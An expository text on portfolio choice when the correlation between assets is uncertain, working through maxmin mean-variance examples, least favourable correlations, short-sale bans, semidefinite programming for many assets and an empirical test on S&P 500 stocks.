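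When the means are also uncertain, the investor first replaces each mean with its least favourable value. Suppose the correlation is between 0 and 0.4 and each excess return could be 1 percentage point away from its estimate. For an investor who owns both assets, the worst excess returns are 9 and 5 per cent. Their ratio is 0.56, still above the correlation's upper limit of 0.4, so she buys both, with 41.7 per cent in the stronger asset and 8.3 per cent in the weaker. If each estimate could be off by 4 points, the worst excess returns are 6 and 2 per cent, with a ratio of 0.33. She then puts 30 per cent in the stronger asset and nothing in the weaker, although she would buy both if she were sure of the estimates.

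Doubt about the means also makes shorting the weaker asset less attractive. The two kinds of doubt therefore reinforce each other in widening the range of estimates for which she holds only one asset. Pham and colleagues also find three cases when they allow for both.

*Optimal Investment with Stochastic Interest Rates and Ambiguity* (2023) applies similar reasoning to a bond and a stock. The investor takes speculative positions in both if their worst-case Sharpe ratios are close enough, given the limit on the correlation. If one ratio is much lower, she takes no speculative position in that asset, though she may still own the bond to protect against changes in interest rates. The paper argues that a portfolio without the stock is not extreme, since the same investor would sell the stock short if there were no ambiguity.

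### Negative Sharpe ratios

If an asset has a negative expected excess return, the investor can treat a short position in it as a new asset with a positive one. This reverses the signs of its Sharpe ratio and its correlation with the other asset, and the three cases then apply. Jiang and colleagues state the result with signed ratios. If |S₁| > |S₂|, the investor holds only the first asset exactly when S₂/S₁ lies in the interval, including its endpoints.

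Suppose the second asset has an excess return of −2 per cent, so that S₂/S₁ is −0.2.

| Interval | Correlation used | Holdings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 54.2% and −20.8% |
| −0.5 to 0.1 | −0.2 | 50% and 0 |
| −0.6 to −0.4 | −0.4 | 54.8% and 11.9% |

In the last row she buys an asset that she expects to earn less than the riskless rate. Its correlation with the stronger asset is at most −0.4, so she can be sure that it is worth its cost as insurance. If the interval includes −0.2, she can't be sure, and she neither buys the asset nor shorts it.

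If both excess returns are negative, the investor reverses both positions, and the correlation between them stays the same. If the two Sharpe ratios are equal and positive, the quotient is 1, which is above any upper limit the interval can have, so she owns both assets however wide the interval is.

### Which assets count as the basic ones

An investor who is sufficiently unsure of the correlation between two assets holds only one of them. This seems to raise a difficulty when the assets can be combined into funds. Suppose a bank offers her the stronger asset and a fund divided equally between the two, and she is also unsure how that asset and the fund are correlated. The same argument would seem to favour holding only one of these, possibly the fund, although she can build exactly the same portfolios from either pair.

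Jiang and colleagues resolve the difficulty by pointing out that the result requires known volatilities. The fund's excess return is 8 per cent, but its volatility is 15.5 per cent if the correlation is 0.2 and 18.4 per cent if it is 0.7. Its Sharpe ratio is therefore between 0.43 and 0.52, and the three-case solution does not apply to the fund directly. If the investor treats both the volatility and the correlation as uncertain, she again holds only the stronger of the original assets.

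So the choice of basic assets is an assumption about what the investor knows. If she had a long, reliable record of returns for the fund and both assets, she could work out the correlation from the three volatilities and would face no ambiguity. If an investor knows two funds well but not the securities inside them, the funds are the natural basic assets, and she may hold only one of them, though that fund could contain hundreds of shares.

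### Who derived the result

Several groups reached the two-asset solution at about the same time, by different routes. In *Portfolio Optimization with Ambiguous Correlation and Stochastic Volatilities*, Fouque, Pun and Wong (2016) listed four cases for an investor who trades continuously. Ismail and Pham showed that the fourth case cannot occur. Liu and Zeng solved the one-period problem and called the outcome of holding only one asset anti-diversification, a term that M. B. Goldman had introduced in 1979 for investors who buy and hold over an infinite horizon.

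*Limited participation under ambiguity of correlation* (Huang, Zhang and Zhu, 2017) derives the same portfolio rule and uses it to study market prices. Jiang and colleagues note that Easley, O'Hara and Liyan Yang had derived essentially the same portfolio in 2015, in work on hedge fund regulation.

In a market, expected returns change with prices. If every investor thought the correlation lay between 0.2 and 0.7, nobody would own the weaker asset at an excess return of 6 per cent. Its price would have to fall until the excess return rose above 7 per cent, assuming the stronger asset still earned 10. In the model of Huang, Zhang and Zhu, only some investors are naive and unsure of the correlation, and they may stay out of an asset to avoid the ambiguity. The lower-quality asset then earns a positive excess return in equilibrium. Changes in the number of naive investors, or in how unsure they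 are, can cause a flight to quality, but prices do not move steadily in one direction.

Huang, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Asset allocation, limited participation and flight‐to‐quality under ambiguity of correlation*, extend the analysis to three types of trader with different amounts of information. The less informed traders weigh the benefit of diversification against their dislike of an uncertain correlation. Better-informed traders do not always hold more of the risky assets than less informed traders do.

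## When the worst case is an extreme parameter value

For any fixed portfolio of two assets, one end of the correlation interval is always a worst case, meaning a correlation at which that portfolio has its lowest value. The least favourable correlation is the one at which an investor would do worst even if she knew it and chose her portfolio to suit, and it can lie inside the interval. It was 0.6 when the interval ran from 0.2 to 0.7. Checking only the ends of the interval is enough for a fixed portfolio under fairly general conditions, but it can miss the least favourable correlation.

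### Extreme priors and extreme parameters

Suppose a farmer thinks that wet, normal and dry seasons each have a probability of at least 0.2. Her set of priors is a triangle, and each corner gives one season a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2. A crop with utilities of 10, 6 and 1 in the three seasons has an expected utility of 7.4, 5.8 or 3.8 at the corners. Every other prior in the set is a mixture of the corners, and the crop's expected utility under it is the same mixture of these three numbers. No such mixture can be below 3.8, so the farmer needs only three calculations to find the minimum.

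Heinz Bauer proved in 1958 that a continuous concave function on a compact convex set reaches its minimum at an extreme point of the set. Expected utility is linear in the prior, and a linear function is concave, so the theorem covers every maxmin problem with a compact convex set of priors. Other priors may tie with the extreme point for the minimum. Ball (2023), in *Bauer’s Maximum Principle for Quasiconvex Functions*, showed that a weaker condition, quasi-concavity, is enough in the version for minima. A function is quasi-concave if its value at a mixture of two points is never below the lower of its values at those points.

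The amount of work the theorem saves depends on the shape of the set. A triangle has only three extreme points to check, but every point on the surface of an ellipsoid is extreme, so the theorem rules out only the ellipsoid's interior.

The theorem is also less helpful when a parameter such as a correlation describes the priors. An equal mixture of two joint normal distributions with correlations of 0 and 0.4 has a correlation of 0.2, but it is not normal. No distribution in the family is a mixture of the others, so each one is an extreme point of the set of priors, including those with correlations in the middle of the interval. The investor therefore can't use Bauer's theorem alone to find the worst correlation.

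She needs to know how a portfolio's expected utility changes with the parameter. If it only rises or only falls, one end of the interval is worst. An end is also worst if expected utility rises to a peak and then falls, because it is then quasi-concave in the parameter.

### The slope in the correlation

When returns are jointly normal and the investor is risk-averse, a portfolio's expected utility moves in only one direction as the correlation rises. Let W be the return on a portfolio with holdings w₁ and w₂ in two assets with volatilities σ₁ and σ₂. The correlation ρ affects the distribution of W only through its variance, which changes by 2w₁w₂σ₁σ₂ per unit of correlation.

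To find the effect of the variance on expected utility, suppose it rises by a small amount v. For a normal return, this is equivalent to adding an independent normal shock ε with mean zero and variance v. For small shocks,

u(W + ε) ≈ u(W) + ε·u′(W) + ½ε²·u″(W).

The average of ε is zero and the average of ε² is v, so expected utility changes by ½v·E[u″(W)]. Combining the two effects gives

slope of E[u(W)] in ρ = w₁w₂σ₁σ₂·E[u″(W)].

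This is a case of Price's theorem, which Robert Price published in 1958 and is best known in engineering. Price covered products of functions of one variable each, and McMahon extended the theorem in 1964 to any function of two variables. Voigtlaender (2017), in *A general version of Price's theorem*, proved it rigorously for any number of variables and allowed functions with kinks. *A Stein Identity for q-Gaussians with Bounded Support* (2026) derives the theorem for normal variables with any means. In that version, the derivative of the expected value with respect to each entry of the covariance matrix is half the expected cross-derivative. The covariance of two assets appears in two entries, so the two halves add up to the formula above.

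A risk-averse investor has a concave utility function, so u″ is never positive. The rule found earlier for the mean-variance criterion therefore holds for every concave utility function when returns are normal. The upper limit of the correlation is worst for an investor who owns both assets, and the lower limit is worst for one who shorts one of them.

For example, suppose an investor counts each point of return below the riskless rate twice and each point above it once. Her utility function is straight except at the riskless rate, where its slope drops from 2 to 1, so E[u″(W)] is minus the probability density of W at that rate. She splits her wealth equally between the two assets from the last section, which have excess returns of 10 and 6 per cent and volatilities of 20 per cent. At a correlation of zero, the density is 2.40, so the slope of her expected utility with respect to the correlation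 is −0.01 × 2.40, or −0.024. A rise of 0.1 in the correlation therefore lowers her expected utility by about 0.24 percentage points.

The argument that the highest correlation is the worst case for two long positions depends on concave utility. A manager with the same portfolio might receive a bonus only if it beats the riskless rate by at least 12 percentage points. The portfolio's expected excess return is only 8 per cent, so the extra variance from a higher correlation makes a bonus more likely. The chance is 39 per cent at a correlation of zero and 41 per cent at 0.6, so the manager's worst case is the lowest correlation.

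### Returns that are not normal

Perfect co-movement is the worst case for a risk-averse investor who owns both assets, whatever the distribution of each asset's return. Suppose the first asset earns 30, 10 or −20 per cent in three equally likely states, and the second earns 20, 5 or −15 per cent. If their good and bad states coincide, a portfolio split equally between them earns 25, 7.5 or −17.5 per cent. If each does best when the other does worst, it earns 7.5, 7.5 or 0 per cent. The average is 5 per cent either way, but the first set of returns is much more spread out.

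For a general proof, let x and y be high returns from the two holdings, and x′ and y′ lower ones. For any concave utility function,

u(x + y) + u(x′ + y′) ≤ u(x + y′) + u(x′ + y),

because both sides divide the same total between two states and the left side divides it less evenly. Wherever a high return on one asset coincides with a low return on the other, we can swap the second asset's returns between two equally likely states so that high meets high and low meets low. The swap leaves each asset's own distribution unchanged and can't raise expected utility. Repeated swaps end in perfect co-movement.

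A further formula compares any two joint distributions with the same separate distributions of returns. Let H(x, y) be the probability that the first asset earns at most x and the second at most y under one of them, and G(x, y) the same probability under the other. Under mild conditions,

E_H[u(W)] − E_G[u(W)] = w₁w₂ ∬ (H(x, y) − G(x, y))·u″(W(x, y)) dx dy,

where W(x, y) is the portfolio's return when the assets earn x and y. If H is at least as large as G for every x and y, statisticians call H more concordant. Every risk-averse investor who owns both assets then finds H at least as bad as G, and every one who owns one and shorts the other finds it at least as good. Joint normal distributions with fixed means and volatilities become more concordant as the correlation rises, which agrees with Price's theorem. Perfect co-movement is the most concordant distribution of all, because H(x, y)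 can't exceed the probability that either asset alone stays within its limit.

Without normality, a higher correlation does not guarantee more concordance. In both markets below, each asset loses 30 per cent with probability 0.1, gains 30 per cent with probability 0.1, and otherwise earns nothing.

| Joint outcome | Market with correlation 0.5 | Market with correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Both lose 30% | 10% | 5% |
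| One loses 30%, the other earns nothing | 0 | 10% |
| Both earn nothing | 70% | 75% |
| One gains 30%, the other earns nothing | 20% | 0 |
| Both gain 30% | 0 | 10% |

A mean-variance investor with half her wealth in each asset prefers the market with the lower correlation. An investor who mainly worries about losing more than 20 per cent prefers the other market, where such a loss is half as likely. A range for the correlation is therefore not enough to identify the worst case, unless the investor assumes normal returns or uses a criterion that depends only on variance.

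Pflug and Pohl examine several measures of risk for an investor who knows each asset's distribution but nothing about how the assets move together. If she can't sell short, perfect co-movement gives the highest variance, standard deviation and Average-Value-at-Risk (the average loss in, say, the worst 5 per cent of cases). It does not always give the highest Value-at-Risk (the smallest loss within that worst 5 per cent).

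Suppose each of two losses is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to $1 million. If the losses always rise and fall together, the total in the worst 5 per cent of cases ranges from $1.9 million to $2 million, so the Value-at-Risk is $1.9 million. If they instead move in opposite directions within that worst 5 per cent, and together otherwise, the total there is always $1.95 million. This raises the Value-at-Risk to $1.95 million, although the average total loss in those cases is the same. Like the manager's bonus, Value-at-Risk depends only on whether a result passes a threshold, not by how much.

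For long positions in three or more assets, the worst case is still that all the assets are perfectly positively correlated. For someone who owns one asset and shorts another, the worst case is that the two are perfectly negatively correlated. That case has no simple counterpart with three or more assets, because two assets that both move against a third must move with each other.

### A worst prior that is not extreme

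The worst-case mean-variance criterion can have its minimum strictly inside the set of priors. Suppose an asset pays 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise, and A = 4, so that the criterion is the mean minus twice the variance. The mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the asset's value is

p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p.

The value is 0 when p is 0 or ½, and −0.125 when p is ¼. If the investor knows only that p lies between 0 and ½, the value at either endpoint is higher than the worst case.

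Bauer's theorem doesn't apply because variance is concave in the prior. The variance is the average squared return minus the square of the average return. The average squared return is linear in the prior, and subtracting the square of a linear function gives a concave one. When an investor mixes two priors with different means, the gap between the means adds to the variance. Because the criterion subtracts the variance, it is convex in the prior, and a convex function can have its minimum anywhere in the set of priors.

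The minimum is interior only because the criterion violates monotonicity. It ranks an asset that pays 1 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise below one that always pays 0, even though the first never pays less and sometimes pays more. If the decision-maker's preferences respected monotonicity, a higher chance of the payment could never harm her, so the lowest p would always be her worst case. Under expected utility, for example, the asset's value is u(0) + p(u(1) − u(0)), which is smallest at the lowest p.

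The failure occurs only when the stakes are large. If the asset pays a fraction k of the investor's wealth, the worst p between 0 and 1 is ½ − 1/(Ak) when Ak is above 2, and 0 otherwise. With A = 4, the failure does not occur if the asset pays half her wealth or less.

The asset's value can also depend on whether the set of priors includes mixtures. An investor who thinks p can only be 0 or ½ values the asset at 0, but if she also allows the probabilities in between, its value falls to −0.125. Adding mixtures never changes the choices of a maxmin expected-utility maximiser, however.

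None of this affects the uncertain-correlation problem. When the investor knows the mean returns, a portfolio has the same mean M under every prior, and its variance is the expected value of (W − M)², which is linear in the prior. An extreme point is therefore again a worst case. Convexity in the prior still allows the use of the minimax theorem, because it satisfies the theorem's condition on the priors.

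### Testing the ends of the interval

For each portfolio, the mean-variance criterion is linear in ρ, so its worst case lies at an end of the interval. The maximum of these lines over all portfolios is the best value an investor could attain if she knew the correlation. Because it is a maximum of straight lines, this value is convex in ρ, like the bettor's best chance of winning in the urn example. The least favourable correlation is where this value is lowest. If the value falls and then rises within the interval, that correlation lies inside the interval, even though each portfolio's worst case is at an end.

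The investor can check this without plotting the whole curve. At any correlation, the line for the best portfolio touches the upper edge, so the two have the same slope there:

slope of the best attainable value in ρ = −A·w₁w₂σ₁σ₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the best holdings for that correlation. Ismail and Pham prove the corresponding result for the squared Sharpe ratio. Its slope always has the opposite sign to the product of the holdings.

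So she solves two ordinary problems, one for each end of the interval, and looks at the signs of the holdings. If she would own both assets at the upper limit, the value is still falling there. Because the curve is convex, the value falls across the whole interval, so the upper limit is least favourable. If she would own one asset and short the other at the lower limit, the value is already rising there, so the lower limit is least favourable. If she would own both at the lower limit but short one at the upper, the least favourable correlation is in between.

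When the correlation can range from 0.2 to 0.7 and A = 5, the best holdings at 0.2 are 45.8 and 20.8 per cent, and the slope is −1.9 percentage points per unit of correlation. At 0.7 the best holdings are 56.9 and −9.8 per cent, and the slope is +1.1 points. The slopes have opposite signs, so the minimum is inside the interval. Pham and colleagues call positions with the same sign directional trading and positions with opposite signs spread trading. Directional trading is least diversified at the upper limit of the correlation, while spread trading is least profitable at the lower limit.

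For two assets with no other restrictions, the Sharpe quotient gives the same answer more quickly, but the test is more useful when the quotient no longer applies. Suppose a fund can hold at most 40 per cent of its wealth in any one asset. It then holds 40 per cent in the stronger asset, and the best holding of the weaker one for a known correlation ρ is (30 − 40ρ) per cent. That is 22 per cent at a correlation of 0.2 and 2 per cent at 0.7. Both assets have positive holdings at both ends of the range, so the least favourable correlation is now 0.7 instead of 0.6, and the fund holds 40 per cent in the stronger asset and 2 per cent in the weaker one. Because the cap reduces the fund's exposure to the stronger asset's risk, a little of the weaker asset is worth holding even at the highest correlation.

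If returns are normal and the investor can borrow and sell short freely, the least favourable correlation doesn't depend on the mean-variance criterion. A higher Sharpe ratio offers a higher expected return at every level of volatility, which every risk-averse investor prefers, so they are all worst off at the correlation that minimises the highest attainable Sharpe ratio. The slope formula also gives them all the same worst correlation for a given portfolio, so the saddle points from the mean-variance problem carry over. Investors with different utility functions hold the two assets in the same proportions and differ only in how much they invest.

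### A ban on short sales

If the investor can't sell short, w₁w₂ is never negative, so the highest correlation in the interval is a worst case for every portfolio available to her. It is therefore also a least favourable correlation, so she can set ρ to its upper limit and solve an ordinary mean-variance problem with short sales banned.

The table compares an investor's choices with and without the ban, using the two assets with excess returns of 10 and 6 per cent.

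| Interval | Holdings with short sales | Holdings under the ban | Guaranteed value under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 45.2% and 11.9% | 45.2% and 11.9% | 2.62% |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 50% and 0 | 50% and 0 | 2.50% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 56.9% and −9.8% | 50% and 0 | 2.50% |

In the second row, the ban changes the least favourable correlation but not the portfolio. An investor who can't sell short gets 2.50 per cent at every known correlation from 0.6 upwards, because she holds only the stronger asset. Every correlation from 0.6 to the upper limit of 0.7 is therefore least favourable. In the third row, the ban lowers her guaranteed value by 0.05 percentage points, because she can no longer use the weaker asset as a hedge.

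The ban also makes it harder to recognise ambiguity aversion from an investor's holdings. An investor who was certain that the correlation was 0.7 and could not sell short would hold exactly the portfolio in the second row. Like the ambiguity-averse investor, she would keep it unchanged as the weaker asset's excess return moved between 2 and 7 per cent. If both could sell short, we could tell them apart, because the certain investor would short the weaker asset at any excess return below 7 per cent.

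With more than two assets, the ban makes the highest value of every correlation a worst case, provided those values together form a valid correlation matrix. When the investor knows nothing about how the returns move together, the worst case is perfect co-movement, and Pflug and Pohl prove that an optimal portfolio can then consist of a single asset. The investor must put all her wealth in risky assets, and she maximises a score equal to expected return minus λ times a measure of risk. A portfolio's risk must never exceed the sum of its positions' separate risks, must equal that sum under perfect co-movement, and must grow in proportion to position size. Average-Value-at-Risk meets all these conditions. In the worst case, a portfolio's score is therefore the weighted average of its assets' scores, which cannot exceed the score of the best single asset.

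Variance and standard deviation do not meet the conditions, so an investor who uses them may still divide her money between assets. In Pflug and Pohl's example, one asset's return is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the other's is twice the square of such a number, so it has a higher mean and more risk. An investor who uses Average-Value-at-Risk never gains by combining the two. One who uses the standard deviation holds both only when λ is between about 0.53 and 0.58, and one who uses the variance holds both when λ is between about 0.44 and 1.

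## Portfolios of many assets

With three or more assets, correlations constrain one another. If asset 1 has a correlation of 0.8 with both asset 2 and asset 3, then assets 2 and 3 must have a correlation of at least 0.28 with each other. An investor who sets a separate range for each pair may therefore allow for combinations that cannot occur.

### Which correlations can occur together

A correlation matrix is a table of the correlations between all pairs of assets. It is valid only if no portfolio has a negative variance under it. For three assets, Liu and Zeng state the condition as

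ρ₁₂² + ρ₁₃² + ρ₂₃² − 2ρ₁₂ρ₁₃ρ₂₃ < 1,

with each correlation between −1 and 1. The strict inequality also rules out portfolios of risky assets with no variance at all.

The correlations also can't all be strongly negative. Suppose n equally volatile assets all have the same correlation ρ with one another. The variance of a portfolio with equal amounts of each is proportional to

n + n(n − 1)ρ,

which is negative when ρ is below −1/(n − 1). The common correlation therefore can't fall below −0.5 with three assets, −0.11 with ten or −0.02 with fifty.

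The correlation intervals for all the pairs form a box, and some of its corners may not be valid correlation matrices. For example, if the three correlations among three assets each range from −0.6 to 0.2, they cannot all be −0.6. Upper limits can conflict too. If assets 2 and 3 are uncorrelated, they cannot both have a correlation of 0.9 with asset 1.

For a given portfolio, the criterion is still linear in each correlation. The worst corner of the box takes the upper limit for every pair of positions with the same sign and the lower limit for every pair with opposite signs. When that corner is invalid, the worst case lies on the edge of the valid region. For example, suppose a portfolio has equal holdings of three assets, each with a volatility of 20 per cent. Assets 2 and 3 are uncorrelated, and asset 1 has a correlation of up to 0.9 with each. The invalid corner would give the portfolio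 a volatility of 17.1 per cent, but the highest possible volatility is 16.1 per cent, which occurs when both of asset 1's correlations are 0.71.

### Computing the worst correlation matrix

Let s be the list of Sharpe ratios and R the correlation matrix. An investor who knew R could reach a squared Sharpe ratio of s′R⁻¹s, so the least favourable matrix is the valid one in the box that makes this number smallest. The function is convex in R, and so is the set of valid matrices in the box, so any local minimum is a global one. The difficulty is that R appears as an inverse. Liu and Zeng remove the inverse in two steps:

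1. Introduce a number t, and minimise t subject to s′R⁻¹s ≤ t.
2. Build a larger matrix by adding s to R as an extra row and column, with t in the new corner. Replace the condition in step 1 by the requirement that this larger matrix be positive semidefinite, which means that the expression below is never negative.

For any list of numbers x and any number y, the larger matrix gives

x′Rx + 2y·s′x + t·y².

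For fixed y, this expression is smallest at x = −yR⁻¹s, where it equals y²(t − s′R⁻¹s). The expression is therefore nonnegative for all x and y exactly when t is at least s′R⁻¹s, so the two conditions are equivalent.

The unknown correlations and t now appear only as entries of a matrix. The problem is a semidefinite programme, which means it has a linear objective, linear limits and a requirement that some matrix be positive semidefinite. Standard software solves it by interior-point methods, which approach the minimum from inside the permitted region. The investor then computes R⁻¹s for the solution and divides each entry by Aσᵢ to get her holdings.

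Checking the corners one by one would be impractical. Only corners that match some pattern of long and short positions can be worst for a portfolio, but a hundred assets have 2⁹⁹ such patterns, even counting a pattern and its reverse as one.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the least favourable matrix and its best portfolio form a saddle point for any closed, convex set of valid matrices. Several matrices may be least favourable, but they all lead to the same portfolio.

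As with two assets, the slope of the best attainable value with respect to the correlation between assets i and j is −Awᵢwⱼσᵢσⱼ. Liu and Zeng show that if the least favourable matrix is positive definite and one of its correlations lies strictly between its limits, the slope there must be zero, so the investor leaves out at least one of the two assets.

### Complete ignorance of correlation

If one asset has a higher Sharpe ratio than all the others, an investor who treats every valid correlation matrix as possible holds only that asset, in the amount m₁/(Aσ₁²).

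To prove this, number the assets so that asset 1 has the highest Sharpe ratio, and take a matrix in which asset i has a correlation of sᵢ/s₁ with asset 1. The first column of R is then s/s₁, so

R·(s₁, 0, …, 0)′ = s, and therefore R⁻¹s = (s₁, 0, …, 0)′.

The best portfolio for this matrix contains only asset 1. The portfolio's variance does not depend on any correlation, so the matrix and the portfolio form a saddle point. In the terms of the two-asset problem, every other asset has an alpha of zero relative to asset 1.

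A valid matrix of this kind exists whenever each quotient sᵢ/s₁ is between −1 and 1. To construct one, we standardize each return by subtracting its mean and dividing by its volatility. For each asset i other than asset 1, we then let the standardized return be sᵢ/s₁ times asset 1's, plus independent noise. This gives assets i and j a correlation of sᵢsⱼ/s₁². Pham and colleagues instead set the remaining correlations to sⱼ/sᵢ when asset i has the higher ratio. Either choice works because the proof uses only the correlations with asset 1.

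The investor may hold only asset 1 even if she knows something about the correlations. Jiang and colleagues show that she does so exactly when her set contains a matrix in which each other asset i has a correlation of sᵢ/s₁ with asset 1. In the earlier example, the two assets have excess returns of 10 and 6 per cent. If we add a third with an excess return of 4 per cent, and keep all volatilities at 20 per cent and A = 5, the required correlations with asset 1 are 0.6 and 0.4. Their product, 0.24, can serve as the correlation between assets 2 and 3. If each correlation could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7, her set contains the matrix with these three values, so she puts half her wealth in asset 1 and holds neither of the others.

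The proof fails if two assets tie for the highest ratio, because their quotient is 1 and a valid matrix can't contain a correlation of 1, but another argument covers this case. Whatever the investor holds, some valid correlations make all her positions gain and lose almost in step, which brings the portfolio's volatility close to v, the sum of the positions' separate volatilities. Her expected excess return is at most s₁v, so she cannot guarantee more than s₁v − (A/2)v², which is at most s₁²/(2A). When one asset is strictly best, only a portfolio of that asset reaches this limit. When two tie, she can reach it with either asset alone or with any long combination of the two, provided v = s₁/A, so she is indifferent among these portfolios.

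When two assets have the same Sharpe ratio, s₁, there is also no least favourable correlation. Pham and colleagues point out that the squared Sharpe ratio for the two together is 2s₁²/(1 + ρ), which approaches s₁² as ρ rises towards 1 but never reaches it. A little information about the correlation is enough to determine the investor's choice: if both assets have an excess return of 10 per cent and she is sure that their correlation is at most 0.99, she puts 25.1 per cent of her wealth in each.

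### Three assets

Pham and colleagues solve the three-asset problem completely for a box in which every combination is valid. There are eleven possibilities. The investor may hold only the asset with the highest Sharpe ratio. She may hold any two of the three, either both long or one long and one short, which gives six possibilities. Or she may hold all three, in one of four patterns of long and short positions.

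To see whether she leaves out asset 3, start with the two-asset solution for assets 1 and 2. Given those holdings, asset 3's alpha is

m₃ − Aσ₃(w₁σ₁ρ₁₃ + w₂σ₂ρ₂₃).

If the alpha is zero for some correlations in the box, she has no reason to buy or short the asset. When she owns both of the other assets, higher correlations lower the alpha, so she only needs to check its sign with ρ₁₃ and ρ₂₃ both at their lower limits and then both at their upper limits. If she owns one and shorts the other, she checks the sign with one correlation at its lower limit and the other at its upper limit, and then the reverse.

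The table applies this to excess returns of 10, 6 and 4 per cent.

| Range of ρ₁₂ | Range of ρ₁₃ | Range of ρ₂₃ | Holdings of assets 1, 2 and 3 | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 50%, 0, 0 | 2.50% |
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 45.2%, 11.9%, 0 | 2.62% |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 47.9%, 0, 10.4% | 2.60% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 44.6%, 19.6%, 7.1% | 2.96% |
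| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 76.9%, −9.2%, −29.2% | 2.98% |

In the second row, asset 3's alpha is 1.7 per cent when its correlations are 0.2 and −4 per cent when they are 0.7, so she leaves it out. In the third row, she holds the asset with the lowest Sharpe ratio and leaves out the one with the middle ratio, because she knows more about how the lowest-ratio asset moves with the highest-ratio one. In the last two rows, the intervals are narrow enough for her to hold every asset, and the least favourable matrix is a corner of the box.

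She may even leave out the asset with the highest Sharpe ratio, a result that Pham and colleagues call unexpected. Liu and Zeng give an example of three assets with excess returns of 30, 20 and 10 per cent and volatilities of 40, 30 and 20 per cent, which give Sharpe ratios of 0.75, 0.67 and 0.5. The investor knows that assets 2 and 3 are uncorrelated, and combining them gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.83. Asset 1's correlation is between 0.6 and 0.9 with asset 2 and between 0.5 and 0.7 with asset 3. At correlations of 0.6 and 0.7, its alpha relative to the other two is zero. With A = 5, she puts 44 per cent of her wealth in asset 2, 50 per cent in asset 3 and nothing in asset 1.

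The number of cases grows quickly, to as many as 29,515 for ten assets by the same count. For larger portfolios, the semidefinite programme therefore replaces the list of cases.

### Holding everything without depending on the correlation

An investor may hold many assets even when the correlation intervals are wide. Jiang and colleagues consider an investor who believes that all pairs of assets have the same correlation but is unsure what it is. A portfolio is then correlation-invariant if the products wᵢσᵢwⱼσⱼ add up to zero over all pairs. The investor can meet this condition while holding every asset, as long as some positions are short.

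Suppose the common correlation of the three assets is between 0.2 and 0.7. The least favourable value is 0.48, and the investor holds 49.1 per cent in asset 1, 10.6 per cent in asset 2 and −8.7 per cent in asset 3. The volatility of this portfolio is 10.2 per cent at any common correlation, because a higher correlation increases the risk from the two long positions but also makes the short position in asset 3 a better hedge, and the two effects cancel. The guaranteed value is 2.60 per cent.

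In the first row of the table, each correlation had the same range, but the three could differ, and the investor held only asset 1. Her choice therefore depends on both how uncertain each correlation is and whether the correlations can move separately. She can hedge against a single force that drives them all, such as the general level of fear in the market, but she can't construct a similar hedge against correlations that move independently.

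If the common correlation is between 0 and 0.3 instead, the least favourable value is 0.3, and her best portfolio does depend on the correlation.

### Which assets she leaves out

Jiang and colleagues generalise the alpha condition to any number of assets. The investor holds only a given group of assets exactly when some correlation matrix in her set is least favourable for that group and gives every other asset an alpha of zero. When two assets are highly correlated and have similar Sharpe ratios, she often holds only one of them, because a small change in their correlation can move the other's alpha from positive through zero to negative. The assets she keeps therefore tend to have low correlations with one another or very different Sharpe ratios.

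Sometimes an investor knows the correlations within each of two groups, such as domestic and foreign shares, but nothing about the correlations between the groups. The argument for ties then applies to whole groups. Whatever portfolios she holds in the two groups, some valid correlations would make them move almost perfectly together, so combining them may bring no diversification. She therefore holds only the group whose best portfolio has the higher Sharpe ratio, and diversifies fully within it.

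Jiang and colleagues suggest that this can fail when the assets within a group are correlated, and give a numerical example with a pair of assets and a third on its own. But their calculation omits the pair's own correlation from the alpha condition. When it is included, the pair has a Sharpe ratio of 1.30 and the third asset 1.48, so an investor who knows nothing about the correlations between the pair and the third asset holds only the third asset.

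### Inertia with many assets

With more assets, the range of expected returns that leaves a portfolio unchanged has more dimensions. In the first row of the three-asset table, the excess returns of assets 2 and 3 can vary independently between 2 and 7 per cent without causing any trade.

The investor can also leave out the asset with the highest Sharpe ratio. Jiang and colleagues consider a case in which assets 1 and 2 are uncorrelated and asset 3 has the same unknown correlation with both, between 0.2 and 0.7. If assets 1 and 2 have excess returns of 10 and 6 per cent, she puts 50 and 30 per cent of her wealth in them. She holds none of asset 3 if its excess return is between 3.2 and 11.2 per cent. At 11 per cent, asset 3 has the highest Sharpe ratio of the three, but its correlation with the other two might be high enough that adding it would not improve the portfolio.

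Inertia does not require her to leave any asset out. With the common correlation between 0.2 and 0.7, she chooses the portfolio of 49.1, 10.6 and −8.7 per cent for a whole series of expected returns:

| Excess return of asset 1 | Excess return of asset 2 | Excess return of asset 3 | Least favourable correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 3.7% | 0.6% | 0.2 |
| 10.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.48 |
| 10.1% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 0.7 |

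This kind of inertia is weaker because it requires the returns to change together in exactly the right proportions. If only asset 3's excess return rose, she would trade. Jiang and colleagues generalize this by counting dimensions. If the portfolios she might choose form a set with fewer dimensions than the Sharpe ratios that determine them, almost every one of those portfolios is best for a continuous range of Sharpe ratios. This inertia disappears under the smooth ambiguity model, which averages over the possible correlations.

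### A hundred American stocks

Liu and Zeng tested how many stocks an investor with a realistic amount of data would leave out. They used monthly returns from January 1993 to December 2012 for the 319 members of the S&P 500 with complete records. They treated each stock's average return and volatility over the period as known, and gave each correlation a confidence interval. The average correlation was 0.24, and the average 95 per cent interval was also 0.24 wide.

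They then drew between 10 and 100 stocks at random, solved the semidefinite programme, and repeated this 100 times for each number of stocks. With 100 stocks and 95 per cent intervals, the investor held 22 on average, whereas an ordinary mean-variance investor would hold all 100.

In one draw of 100 stocks that Liu and Zeng examined in detail, the investor held 20 stocks with 95 per cent intervals and 16 with 99 per cent intervals. However, they report averages over all draws of 18 stocks with 90 per cent intervals and 24 with 99 per cent intervals, which would mean that she holds more stocks when she is less certain. They may have switched the two averages.

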